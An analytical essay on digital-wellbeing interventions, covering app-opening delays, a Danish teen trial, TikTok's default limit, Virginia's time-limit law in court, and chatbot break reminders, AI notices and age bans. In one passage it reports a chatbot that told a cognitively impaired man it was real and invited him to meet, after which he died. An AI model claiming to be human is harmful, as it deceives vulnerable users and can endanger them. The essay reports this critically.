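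Locking people out of social media can do more harm than barring them from a casino, because friends may use the same app to arrange a lift home or report an emergency. Phone Dashboard allowed for this by letting people opt out of limits permanently, and only about 4% did. Binding limits should include a way out like this, and making users wait seems better than locking them out completely.

The experiment did not include anyone under 18, though its main results were similar for participants under 30. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues doubt that self-set limits will help adolescents as much as adults, since many adolescents may not yet have a settled view of how much social media is good for them. They suggest that parents could set limits for children who can't yet regulate their own use. Such limits need the same justification as other rules imposed on minors.

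## Delays on opening apps and default time limits for teenagers

To set a screen-time limit, people have to decide they want one and then find the setting. Some measures require neither step. A phone can add a delay of a few seconds whenever someone opens a distracting app, and a platform can give every teenager a daily limit that applies unless someone changes it. In a Danish trial, a six-second delay cut teenagers' social media use by about a third. TikTok's default limit of an hour seems to have cut use by about a minute and a half a day.

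### A pause before the app opens

one sec is a phone app that interrupts other apps. The user chooses which ones. Whenever they tap one of these, one sec shows a message that encourages them to think, makes them wait briefly, and gives them the option of not opening the app after all.

Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, people gave up on 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app. They also made 37% fewer attempts by the end of the six weeks than in the first week. Together, these changes cut the number of times the apps opened by 57%.

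The three figures are roughly consistent. For every 100 attempts in the first week, there were 63 in the last. If people gave up on 36% of those, about 40 would succeed, close to the 43 implied by a 57% fall. The drop in attempts is more interesting because the delay starts only after someone tries to open the app, so it can't directly block the attempt itself. People seem to have lost some of the habit of reaching for the app.

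All the participants had installed one sec by choice, so they already wanted to cut down. The study compared their later use with their first week, and some would probably have used the apps less anyway. The researchers also have a stake in the result, since Riedel developed the app and one sec lists Grüning as its lead scientist.

A follow-up experiment with 500 people tested the message, the delay and the option to leave separately, using real social media clips. The option to leave had the strongest effect. The delay also reduced how many clips people watched, but the message did not. This result is encouraging for efforts to avoid coercion, because the option to leave takes nothing away from the user. But the experiment took place online, and the option might have less effect on someone who sees it 50 times a day.

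In a longer study of the app, Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) followed 1,039 users for an average of 13 weeks, according to Grüning's dissertation, *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*. Over time, users opened their chosen apps less often, but when they did try, they were more likely to wait through the delay and continue. They may have stopped paying attention to the delay, or they may have given up the pointless openings and kept the ones they cared about. The fall in total openings makes the second explanation more likely, though both could be true. Some users switched the delay off on certain days of the week and back on again later.

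### Danish teenagers who had not asked for it

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) is better evidence about people who haven't sought help. The authority recruited teenagers aged 13 to 17 through a survey company and schools, and gave a gift card worth about €54 to each one who finished. An adapted version of one sec recorded their social media use for two weeks without interfering, then randomly assigned each of the 269 participants to one of three groups for four weeks.

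- The waiting group had to wait six seconds at every opening, and could then continue or leave.
- The planning group had to enter how long they intended to stay, up to 45 minutes. When the time ran out, they could leave or do a small task, such as tracing a pattern, to get more.
- The reflection group had to answer two questions at every fifth opening, about why they wanted the app and how they felt.

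| Change from the first two weeks | Planning | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on social media | −31% | −36% |
| Number of sessions | −38% | −59% |
| Average length of a session | +27% | +40% |

Participants had been spending an average of 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media. For someone who spent three hours a day, the reduction in the waiting group would be about 65 minutes. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint about the same trial, reports slightly larger reductions of 34% for planning and 38% for waiting.

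The number of sessions fell much more than the total time spent, because the remaining sessions grew longer. The 57% figure from the earlier study measures openings, so it probably overstates how much time those users saved.

The trial had no group without any intervention, but the reflection group can partly serve as a control because its use hardly changed. If the novelty of being in a study or the time of year had caused the reductions in the other groups, use should have fallen in the reflection group too. Participants in that group decided not to open the app after 14% of prompts, compared with 23% in the planning group and 28% in the waiting group, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a message adds little.

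Heavy users in the waiting group cut their time by 42%, though regression to the mean may explain part of that. The researchers couldn't check whether participants had linked all their social media apps to one sec, and the app didn't record use on a laptop or a friend's phone. Participants may have shifted some of the hour they appeared to cut to those unrecorded apps or devices.

Using social media less brought only modest benefits. In the waiting group, the gap between last use at night and first use the next day grew by about 15 minutes, which leaves more time for sleep but doesn't show that participants slept more. Well-being, feelings of social connection and satisfaction with social media did not change significantly, though the waiting group had a slightly weaker sense that they were overusing social media.

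In that group, 56% described the experiment as a positive experience and 10% as a negative one. Most complaints were about wanting to answer a friend quickly. A delay that applied only to the feed, not to messages, would avoid much of this annoyance.

### TikTok's hour

In 2023, TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. When the hour is up, the app asks for a passcode and then lets them continue, according to webjosh's *Sealed TikTok court documents show time limit tool effectively did nothing*. Parents can set a different limit, from 40 minutes to two hours.

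TikTok's own test results became public in October 2024, when reporters obtained redacted parts of a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the prompt shown at the 60-minute limit reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. If every teenager had stopped at 60 minutes, the average would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes, and the actual reduction was about 3% of that.

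The complaint alleges that TikTok never expected a much larger effect. Manila Bulletin's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024) reports that an executive approved the feature only on condition that it had a minimal effect on the company's "core metrics". KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that TikTok judged the feature by three measures. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The company allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or almost 11 minutes a day.

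TikTok's spokesperson replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, TheBlaze reported. That may be true, since lawyers suing a company choose the passages that suit them. A company could also have an innocent reason to re-examine a feature that changes use sharply, such as a fault that locks people out by mistake. But a company that wanted teenagers to spend less time on its app would have measured their time on it first, and TikTok didn't dispute the 1.5-minute figure in its reply.

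In its own complaint, the North Carolina Department of Justice (2024) lists the 60-minute limit among safety features it calls ineffective. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority also calls the effect of TikTok's reminders minimal, but it cites news coverage of the Kentucky case, so this isn't a second measurement.

### When people click past a default

People keep a default when the benefit of changing it doesn't seem worth the effort at that moment. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, quotes Thaler and Sunstein's observation that "a change entails time and effort", which many people prefer to avoid. White also links defaults to situations that prevent deliberation, such as having little time to decide.

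TikTok's limit meets neither condition. Typing a code takes only a moment, and the prompt interrupts the videos, so teenagers can take as long as they like to decide. They are also an hour into a feed they are enjoying. In the British experiment on gambling limits, far more people kept a £50 default when they had to write an email to raise it, even though the money was imaginary.

A six-second wait is hardly more trouble than entering a passcode, so effort alone can't explain why the wait worked so much better. The reason is probably that the two measures interrupt different kinds of use. Someone who opens Instagram because a lesson is dull may expect little from it, and six seconds can be enough to put them off. Danish participants had a median of 50 sessions a day, many of them probably of this kind, so the delay had many chances to work. TikTok's limit appears only once a day, when the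 user has already shown that they want to be there.

Interruptions during use sometimes work. Members of the Danish planning group stopped on 43.5% of the 7,675 occasions when they reached the time they had entered. They had chosen that time a few minutes earlier, and they had to do a task to continue. The trial didn't test these two features separately, but TikTok could easily add both by asking users at the start how long they want to stay.

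The effects of measures that are easy to refuse may also wear off. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* describes an experiment with built-in iPhone settings, chosen because people could easily opt out of them. The old pattern of use began to return after a few days.

### Virginia's one-hour default

Virginia has tried to strengthen the default by letting parents, rather than teenagers, change the limit. Its law, SB 854, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires social media platforms to use commercially reasonable methods to find out which users are under 16, and to limit those users to one hour a day on each service. A parent can raise or lower the limit with verifiable consent. A company that doesn't correct a violation within 30 days of a warning risks a penalty of up to $7,500 per violation.

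A court blocked the law within two months, so nobody knows whether it would reduce use. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube and Reddit, sued on free-speech grounds. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 27 February (2026) explains why the law is probably unconstitutional.

1. The law depends on what people say and who says it. It exempts services that consist mainly of news, sport, entertainment or shopping, as well as material that the provider has selected. American courts therefore apply their hardest test, "strict scrutiny", under which a restriction must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal.
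2. Protecting children is a compelling goal, as NetChoice accepts.
3. The law restricts more speech than it needs to. Adults would have to prove their age to read or post lawful material. A 15-year-old could not finish watching a church service on YouTube that lasted more than an hour, but could watch a religious programme of the same length on a streaming service.
4. The state has milder options. Parents can restrict their children's phones, and Virginia could run a campaign to explain the existing controls.

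The judge added that the law would probably fail an easier test too, partly because it exempts video games, which can also be addictive.

Virginia's lawyers described the one-hour limit as a "parental adjustable default" and compared it to a law that makes concert promoters turn away children whose parents have forbidden them to attend. The judge rejected the comparison because the concert law enforces a ban that parents have chosen, while under SB 854 the state imposes the ban and parents have to lift it.

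That difference matters most for families who never change the setting, because the state's choice would become their rule. Virginia wants this, since its legislature concluded that parents weren't using the controls they already had. The judge replied that the question was whether milder options exist, not whether the law would work. But the test in the precedent quoted in the same passage is whether an alternative "would serve the Government's purpose", and a publicity campaign may not. Messages to Australian gamblers persuaded fewer than one in a hundred to set a limit, though parents may be easier to persuade on behalf of their children.

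Even if the courts allowed it, the law might achieve less than its supporters hope. The one-hour limit applies to each service separately, like the Dutch deposit cap, so a teenager with three apps could spend three hours a day on them, only slightly less than the Danish teenagers averaged before the trial.

Virginia has appealed, arguing that the limit applies to platforms regardless of what their posts are about, according to MediaPost's *Virginia AG Fights To Restore Mandatory Social Media Time Limits*. In August 2026, the Fourth Circuit appeals court voted two to one to keep the block in place during the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*. The block prevents Virginia from enforcing the law against NetChoice's members. At a hearing in October, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere", according to Law360's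 *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*.

Virginia could still win, because other appeals courts have been more favorable to laws on children's social media. The Eleventh Circuit has allowed Florida to enforce its restrictions (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*) and rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law on access for under-16s (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026). The Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio in June 2026, which Masnick attributes to "moral panic" in *Netchoice stories*. These laws restrict access in different ways, so the rulings don't settle whether a state may set a time limit.

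### Changing what happens when the user does nothing

A platform can also change the features that keep people watching. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, and endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might pause. Both are defaults, and they meet White's conditions far better than TikTok's time limit does. The next video begins before the viewer has decided anything, so continuing takes no effort.

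On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists four features: endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok did not properly assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being, including that of minors and vulnerable adults.

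According to PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, the Commission was concerned that a stream of rewarding videos may put users into an "autopilot mode" that weakens self-control. It also cited minors' use at night and how often people reopen the app. The findings were preliminary, and TikTok had the right to respond before a final decision. A decision against the company could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (Daher, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

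*The Cost of Captured Attention*, by 190researchblog, describes an experiment in which researchers built two versions of a news app, one plain and one with game-like rewards, personalised recommendations and tailored notifications. People used the plain version for just under five minutes a day and the other for nearly ten. This is fairly strong evidence that design affects use, but the experiment tested the features together, so it can't show how much each one contributes. Removing features from an app that people have used for years may also have a different effect from leaving them out of a new one. Someone with a firm TikTok habit, for example, might keep watching even if they had to tap "next" for each video.

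Night-time notifications are the easiest of these features to switch off by default for minors, because a teenager who gets no alert at 11 p.m. can still open the app then or read the messages in the morning. TikTok already has "wind-down" features for teenagers after 10 p.m. The Danish trial did not test the effect of turning off notifications, since it changed only what happened after a teenager tapped an app.

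### How the delay, the default and the missing feature answer the autonomy questions

| Question | Short delay on opening an app | Time limit that a passcode dismisses | Autoplay or endless scrolling removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does it serve? | The user's own, if they installed it | The platform's or the state's, unless a parent chose the limit | The regulator's, though many users may share it |
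| How easily can a person refuse it? | By waiting a few seconds, or by removing the delay | In seconds, though under Virginia's law only a parent could | By switching the feature back on, or by tapping for each new video if there is no switch |
| Is it open about itself? | Yes | Yes to the teenager, but the word "limit" may mislead parents | Only if the app explains what has changed |
| Whom does it catch? | Everyone who opens the app, even for a quick reply | Every minor who passes the hour | Everyone who used the feature |
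| Are they competent adults? | Yes, if adults installed it, but not in the Danish trial | No, though some nearly are | Many are |

A delay that adults install themselves raises no serious objection. A platform that added one for everybody would be paternalistic, but the burden would be small. A six-second delay adds up to five minutes a day for someone who opens the app 50 times. The platform should still let adults switch the delay off, because some have good reasons to open an app often, such as running a shop through Instagram.

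The delay should also be visible. *Gradual Interventions* describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues that made taps and swipes slightly harder, and presents this as a subtler way to reduce phone use. If an app did this without telling users, they would probably blame a faulty screen. Hausman and Welch object to this kind of hidden steering, even though each swipe takes almost no extra effort.

Removing autoplay lets adults decide whether to watch another video, a decision the platform had been making for them. Removing personalised recommendations is harder to justify, because they also help people find things they value. It is better to let people turn them on and off. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes SwitchTube, a version of YouTube built for research that lets people choose between hiding and showing recommendations.

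The same paper points out that existing tools respond to people's behavior, such as how long they have been using an app, not their state of mind. A delay is therefore the same whether someone opens an app out of boredom or for something urgent. A tool that could distinguish the two would bother people less, but *Before You Scroll Again* tries to predict regretted sessions partly from wearable sensors, which many people would find more intrusive than a six-second wait.

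For minors, the Danish results make a short delay a better default than TikTok's one-hour limit. The delay reduced use far more and never stopped a teenager from reaching a friend. A parent could decide whether a 13-year-old may turn it off, while a 17-year-old could reasonably decide alone. A platform could set this default for everyone who gives an age under 18, without checking adults' documents, although children who lie about their age would avoid it.

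## Timed reminders in chatbots

The delay in the Danish trial interrupted teenagers as they opened an app. For chatbots, lawmakers have mostly chosen a message that appears after hours of conversation and that the user can ignore, which is milder than the delay.

Timed reminders in chatbots are of two kinds, break reminders, which suggest that the user stop for a while, and AI notices, which state that the user is talking to software, not a person. Laws often combine them, but they suit different problems. A break reminder might help someone who has lost track of time, and an AI notice might help someone who thinks a human is writing the replies. A man who has spent four hours with a companion chatbot that he knows is software may well need a break, but an AI notice gives him no new information.

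### What users see

OpenAI added a break reminder to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up headed "Just checking in", with the question "You’ve been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" It has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither offers to end the conversation. OpenAI's stated aim was to keep users in control of their time. The company said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders show up, but didn't say how long a session must last before one appears.

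The legal requirements differ in who sees a message, when, and what it contains.

| | Who sees it | When | Break reminder | AI notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI's own measure) | People in long sessions | OpenAI gives no threshold | Yes | No |
| California | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours | Yes | Yes |
| New York | All users of AI companions | At the start, though once a day is enough, then at least every three hours | No | Yes |
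| China, timed reminder | All users of companion services | After every two hours of continuous use | A reminder to watch the time | No |
| China, dependence alert | Users who show signs of over-dependence or addiction | When the company detects the signs | No | Yes |

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires companies to show the three-hour message to minors "by default". That suggests someone may switch it off, but the law doesn't specify who. Adults must get an AI notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, that version would have required AI notices every three hours without limiting them to minors. It would also have required reasonable steps against emotionally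 manipulative ways of keeping people engaged.

The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but excludes customer-service bots and most video-game characters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) argues that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also qualify, so the rule may apply to much more than apps like Replika.

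New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires a spoken or written notice that the user "is not communicating with a human", according to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). Some accounts get this wording wrong, including Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, which describes a notice that the companion is unable to feel human emotions. That phrase comes from a separate New York State Senate bill. The law doesn't mention breaks, although the governor's announcement, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists the AI notice under "Interrupt extended use".

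Other states have copied the three-hour interval. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island had joined New York in requiring AI notices every three hours for all users. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them only for minors, as California does. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

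China's rules on services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 18 of the adopted text, translated in full in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires a two-hour reminder for all users and an alert for dependent users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead lists the two-hour reminder as a duty towards dependent users only.

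Article 19, which is less well known, requires companies to provide an easy way to leave, end the service promptly when a user asks, and not continue the conversation to keep them there. This may matter more to someone who wants to stop. In the one sec experiment, the option to leave had more effect than either the message or the delay. OpenAI's pop-up could include a button that closes the chat.

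### The dispute over AI notices

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that repeatedly reminding users they are talking to a chatbot may be ineffective or even harmful. Their opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* draws on earlier research and doesn't test the reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and an interview by Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert* set out the argument.

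1. People who grow attached to chatbots already know that they aren't human, and this knowledge doesn't prevent the attachment.
2. People confide in chatbots partly because they expect software not to judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. Confiding in someone strengthens attachment, so a notice may encourage the dependence it is supposed to prevent. It may also lead people to share secrets with a company that has no therapist's duty of confidentiality.
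3. Some users draw comfort from a chatbot and are also sad that it isn't human. A notice may make an isolated person feel even more alone.
4. In extreme cases, someone may think of suicide as a way to join the companion in its own reality.

The claim that users already know they are talking to an AI has the best support. In an interview for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius describes an earlier study in which she and Campos-Castillo found people forming lasting friendships and romances with Replika, which is clearly advertised as an AI. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) similarly found that students disclosed personal information to chatbots while recognising the chatbots' limits as partners. But people who chose an app sold as an AI companion are the least likely to mistake it for a human, so these studies can't show how common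 that mistake is among users of other chatbots.

The claim about confiding is weaker. Researchers have good evidence that confiding builds closeness, and some evidence that people confide in chatbots because chatbots aren't human. Nobody seems to have tested whether a notice saying so makes people confide more, and it is hard to see why it would if they already knew.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could answer that a reminder can affect people without informing them. Reminding a widow at dinner that her husband is dead tells her nothing new, but it may ruin her evening. This makes the claim about distress plausible. It also supports the case for reminders, because a notice that can upset someone who already knows the facts might also weaken an attachment.

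The evidence on distress is indirect too. Some Replika users in the earlier study described feeling suicidal after their companion acted completely out of character. That is very different from seeing a line of text at the top of the screen. If the difference matters, companies should keep the notice separate from the companion's own messages, though New York's law doesn't require them to.

The researchers rely on individual cases for the most serious risk. One young person who died by suicide wrote in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot. Two teenagers who died had repeatedly written a phrase used by an online community that believes in moving to other realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that the teenagers' chatbot use and their interest in this belief may both have come from other troubles. The published accounts of the argument don't link any of these deaths to a notice.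 The cases therefore don't show that notices are dangerous, but they are a reason to test notices carefully on vulnerable people.

New York Assembly member Alex Bores supports reminders even though he accepts that people know they are talking to an AI. He thinks they start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder "interrupts that process", as he says in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to include such notices. Both views are consistent with the finding that users already know they are talking to an AI, but supporting either one requires evidence that an interruption every three hours weakens attachment. Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that it does.

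Some people do mistake chatbots for real people. Luria (2025), in *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design*, cites a Reuters report about a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot. The chatbot had told him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York City. Young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people", according to a Common Sense Media assessment of AI toys cited in ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is*.

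A notice might have helped that man, but it would have had to compete with the chatbot's own claim to be human. It would be better to stop chatbots from making that claim. Laestadius supports this and would also ban marketing that leaves it unclear whether a chatbot is human.

New York's notice also doesn't address the belief that a chatbot is conscious. Laestadius points out that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a little sentient. Someone who thinks their companion is a conscious machine will agree that it isn't human and keep using it. The wording in the separate New York bill, that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion", comes closer to addressing this belief but is also more likely to upset people.

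On present evidence, a notice at the start of a conversation that the user is talking to an AI is easy to justify, since it is brief and true and some people need it. The case for repeating it to adults every three hours is weak. The reminders most likely do very little, because most people who see them already know they are talking to an AI.

### Whom a three-hour timer catches

Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults gives some reason to doubt that long chatbot sessions are a sign of trouble, which is the premise of a timer based on session length. The researchers asked people how long their sessions were, how long ago they had started using chatbots, how often they used them and whether their use had grown. Frequency had the strongest link with feeling dependent, with a correlation of 0.53 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, compared with 0.35 for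 growth in use. Session length didn't differ significantly between people who felt dependent and those who didn't.

Suppose a student opens a chatbot 30 times a day for five minutes each time, and can't start an essay or answer a friend without it. Her use adds up to two and a half hours a day, so she never sees a three-hour reminder. A man who spends one Sunday inventing a detective story with a chatbot does see it, although he may not open the app again for a month.

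The survey is a limited guide to these laws, which are about companion chatbots, because few of the people who felt dependent used chatbots for companionship. Someone in love with a chatbot may well have longer sessions than someone who uses it for homework. Milton and colleagues also counted a difference between the groups only if it was large, so they could have missed a moderate one. People who felt dependent were more likely to report becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot, so some of them may still lose track of time.

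The link between frequent use and dependence may also come partly from how participants understood the word "dependent". They tended to describe dependence as constant use, so people who used chatbots constantly may have called themselves dependent for that reason alone. Milton and colleagues warn that their results don't justify changing the law yet, and suggest only that lawmakers consider frequency in future.

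A timer aimed at long sessions needs a rule for when a session ends. California's law refers to "continuing" interactions and China's to continuous use, but neither defines the term. Suppose someone messages a companion every 15 minutes from 8 a.m. to midnight. If the company treats a ten-minute gap as the end of a session, they will never see a reminder. If only an hour's gap ends a session, they will see five reminders. Norway's gambling regulator had a similar dispute over bonus rounds.

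The choice of measure also affects what a company counts as success. OpenAI writes that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, which is a good reason to interrupt long sessions. It also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. In most cases they probably do, but frequent use was the habit most closely tied to feeling dependent in the survey. A company that looked only at return visits could therefore mistake growing dependence for satisfaction.

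China's alert responds to signs of dependence, so it avoids the problem of choosing a time. The adopted text doesn't define those signs, so companies have to choose them. Companies have a commercial reason to find few cases, and a detector for something rare will also wrongly flag many people, as the earlier example of OpenAI's estimate showed. To find cases, companies have to monitor conversations that may be very private. The fines for ignoring the rules are modest, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) unless someone's life or health suffers.

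The alert's content doesn't suit the problem well. When a company finds that a user is over-dependent, it must remind them that an AI generated what they are reading, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's best-supported point is that dependent users generally know this. It would make more sense to show these users what the chatbot may be taking time from, such as sleep, and offer an easy way to stop for the night. Liu Xiaochun, a Chinese academic quoted in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), defends notices for users who begin to confuse virtual emotional connections with real relationships, but they are only some of the people who depend on a chatbot.

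### What a trial would have to measure

No trial of timed reminders in chatbots seems to have been published. The closest evidence comes from gambling, where messages that Danish players could easily dismiss had no significant effect. Reminders might work better or worse in a chatbot, because gamblers lose money as they play and chatbot users may grow attached to the chatbot.

A useful trial would randomly assign users to see a break reminder, a notice that the chatbot is an AI, both or neither. California's message combines the two, so even a good study of it couldn't show which one had an effect.

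The trial would need to measure total use over the day, including use of other chatbots, because someone may dismiss a reminder and stop ten minutes later, or stop and come back an hour later. To test Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument, it would also need to record how much people confided after an AI notice, how they felt in the next few minutes, and whether they became more attached over the following months. Researchers should ask at the start whether people believe the chatbot is human or has feelings, because if AI notices work by correcting a false belief, they should help mainly the people who hold one.

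The trial would have to last for months, since people may stop reading a message they have seen 20 times. It would also have to be very large. If a message cut the share of weekly users who show signs of heightened attachment from OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to 0.12%, researchers would need about 235,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could run a smaller trial by recruiting people who are already attached, but they would have to protect participants who may be in distress.

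Laestadius says that ethical approval for such research would be hard to get and that the companies hold the data. She wants them to work with researchers and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are. Companies could run such experiments legally. California doesn't require repeated notices for adults who aren't being misled, so a company could show the notices to a random subset of these adults. In New York, it could vary the wording or compare a notice every three hours with one every hour.

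Comparing states could also help. Companies must show minors a notice every hour in Washington but only every three hours in neighbouring Oregon. If teenagers in the two states used chatbots similarly before the laws, a later difference in use would suggest that the interval matters. The comparison would fail if companies gave every American teenager the hourly version.

Chinese regulators may find their rules hard to evaluate. Companies' safety assessments must cover how long people use the service, so regulators should have some figures. But 杨 reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the country's largest AI services, also suspended customised characters, including romantic companions. If people in China now spend less time with chatbots, the loss of those characters may explain much more of the drop than the pop-up reminders every two hours.

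### How the reminders answer the autonomy questions

| Question | Break reminder | Repeated AI notice | China's dependence alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does it serve? | The user's own, if they have lost track of time | The state's, though people who are mistaken would want to know | The state's, as the company interprets it |
| How easily can a person refuse it? | By carrying on | By ignoring it, though it will come back | By ignoring the message, but not by avoiding the monitoring |
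| Is it open about itself? | Yes, though OpenAI doesn't state when it appears | Yes | The message is, but the signs that trigger it may be secret |
| Whom does it catch? | People with long sessions, whether or not they are dependent | Companion users in some states, only minors in others | People whom the company flags, some of them wrongly |
| Are they competent adults? | Most are | Most are in New York; California's three-hour rule covers only minors | Most are, though some may be in distress |

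Timed reminders are not coercive. A break reminder needs very little evidence to justify it, because the worst it is likely to do is annoy someone. It would serve users' own goals better if they could choose when it appears. A novelist might want it after four hours, and someone who keeps missing the last bus might want it at 11 p.m.

The repeated AI notice is harder to assess. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, it is harmless to most users but hurts the lonely people it was meant to help. It could then fail the test of asymmetric paternalism, even though the average harm is tiny. Adults who have confirmed that they know they are talking to an AI should be able to turn off the repeats.

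Although its message is mild, China's alert intrudes more than the other two because it requires companies to judge people's mental state from their conversations. The rules also give special protection to minors and elderly people. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose adding mental condition. That would cover a depressed 35-year-old whom the age categories miss, but it would give companies a reason to collect even more sensitive information.

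The right notice for minors depends heavily on age. A six-year-old may believe that a chatbot is a person, so an AI notice makes sense, preferably spoken at the start. Most 16-year-olds know that a chatbot is not a person, and the deaths that worry Laestadius and Campos-Castillo include those of teenagers. California requires the same message for both ages, and only when the company knows that the user is a minor. The state could let companies drop the repeated AI notice for older teenagers and keep the break reminder, which is much less likely to make a lonely teenager feel worse.

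## Time limits, lockouts and age bans for chatbots

Users can ignore a timed reminder, but some stronger controls end the conversation, either for a few hours or permanently. Companies and lawmakers have aimed nearly all of these controls at minors. A parent can lock a 15-year-old out of ChatGPT overnight, but adults have no setting to lock themselves out in the same way.

### Quiet hours, trusted contacts and soft limits

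OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can switch off features such as voice mode or set "quiet hours" when the teenager's account doesn't work. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, quiet hours are off by default, and a parent can set only one window at a time, so a parent who blocks ChatGPT from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. can't also block the school day. There is no daily cap on minutes. Parents can't read the conversations, and the controls end when OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older.

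The teenager can't change the quiet hours but can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. A 14-year-old can therefore regain access to ChatGPT at 11 p.m., and the parent may not see the notice until morning. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with the controls but gave no figures.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an alert system for adults. A user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that may indicate a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message without any details of the chat. The user can remove the contact at any time. The feature may help in an emergency,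 but it doesn't limit use, and heavy use alone doesn't trigger an alert.

Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes two optional settings for adults who use its chatbot, Claude. Users can choose how much daily use triggers a reminder, and which hours of which days to keep free. If they open Claude during those hours, they see a reminder that they set the time aside and a "Continue" button. Anthropic says that "Neither is a hard lock". The settings improve on OpenAI's break reminder and come closer to a limit because the user picks the time, but one tap still dismisses them.

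So neither company lets adults set a binding limit. Adults can install a separate blocker on a phone or browser, but it normally blocks the whole chatbot, including the parts they need for work.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and told Fortune (2025) that this limit would "ramp down" in the coming weeks. Minors made up about 10% of its 20 million users, or roughly two million people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company planned to let them keep making videos, stories and streams with the characters.

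Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reported that families of teenagers who had died by suicide or had mental health crises were suing Character.AI at the time. The company gave a broader reason for the age limit, saying regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the concern is the conversation itself, filtering out sexual or violent material won't address it.

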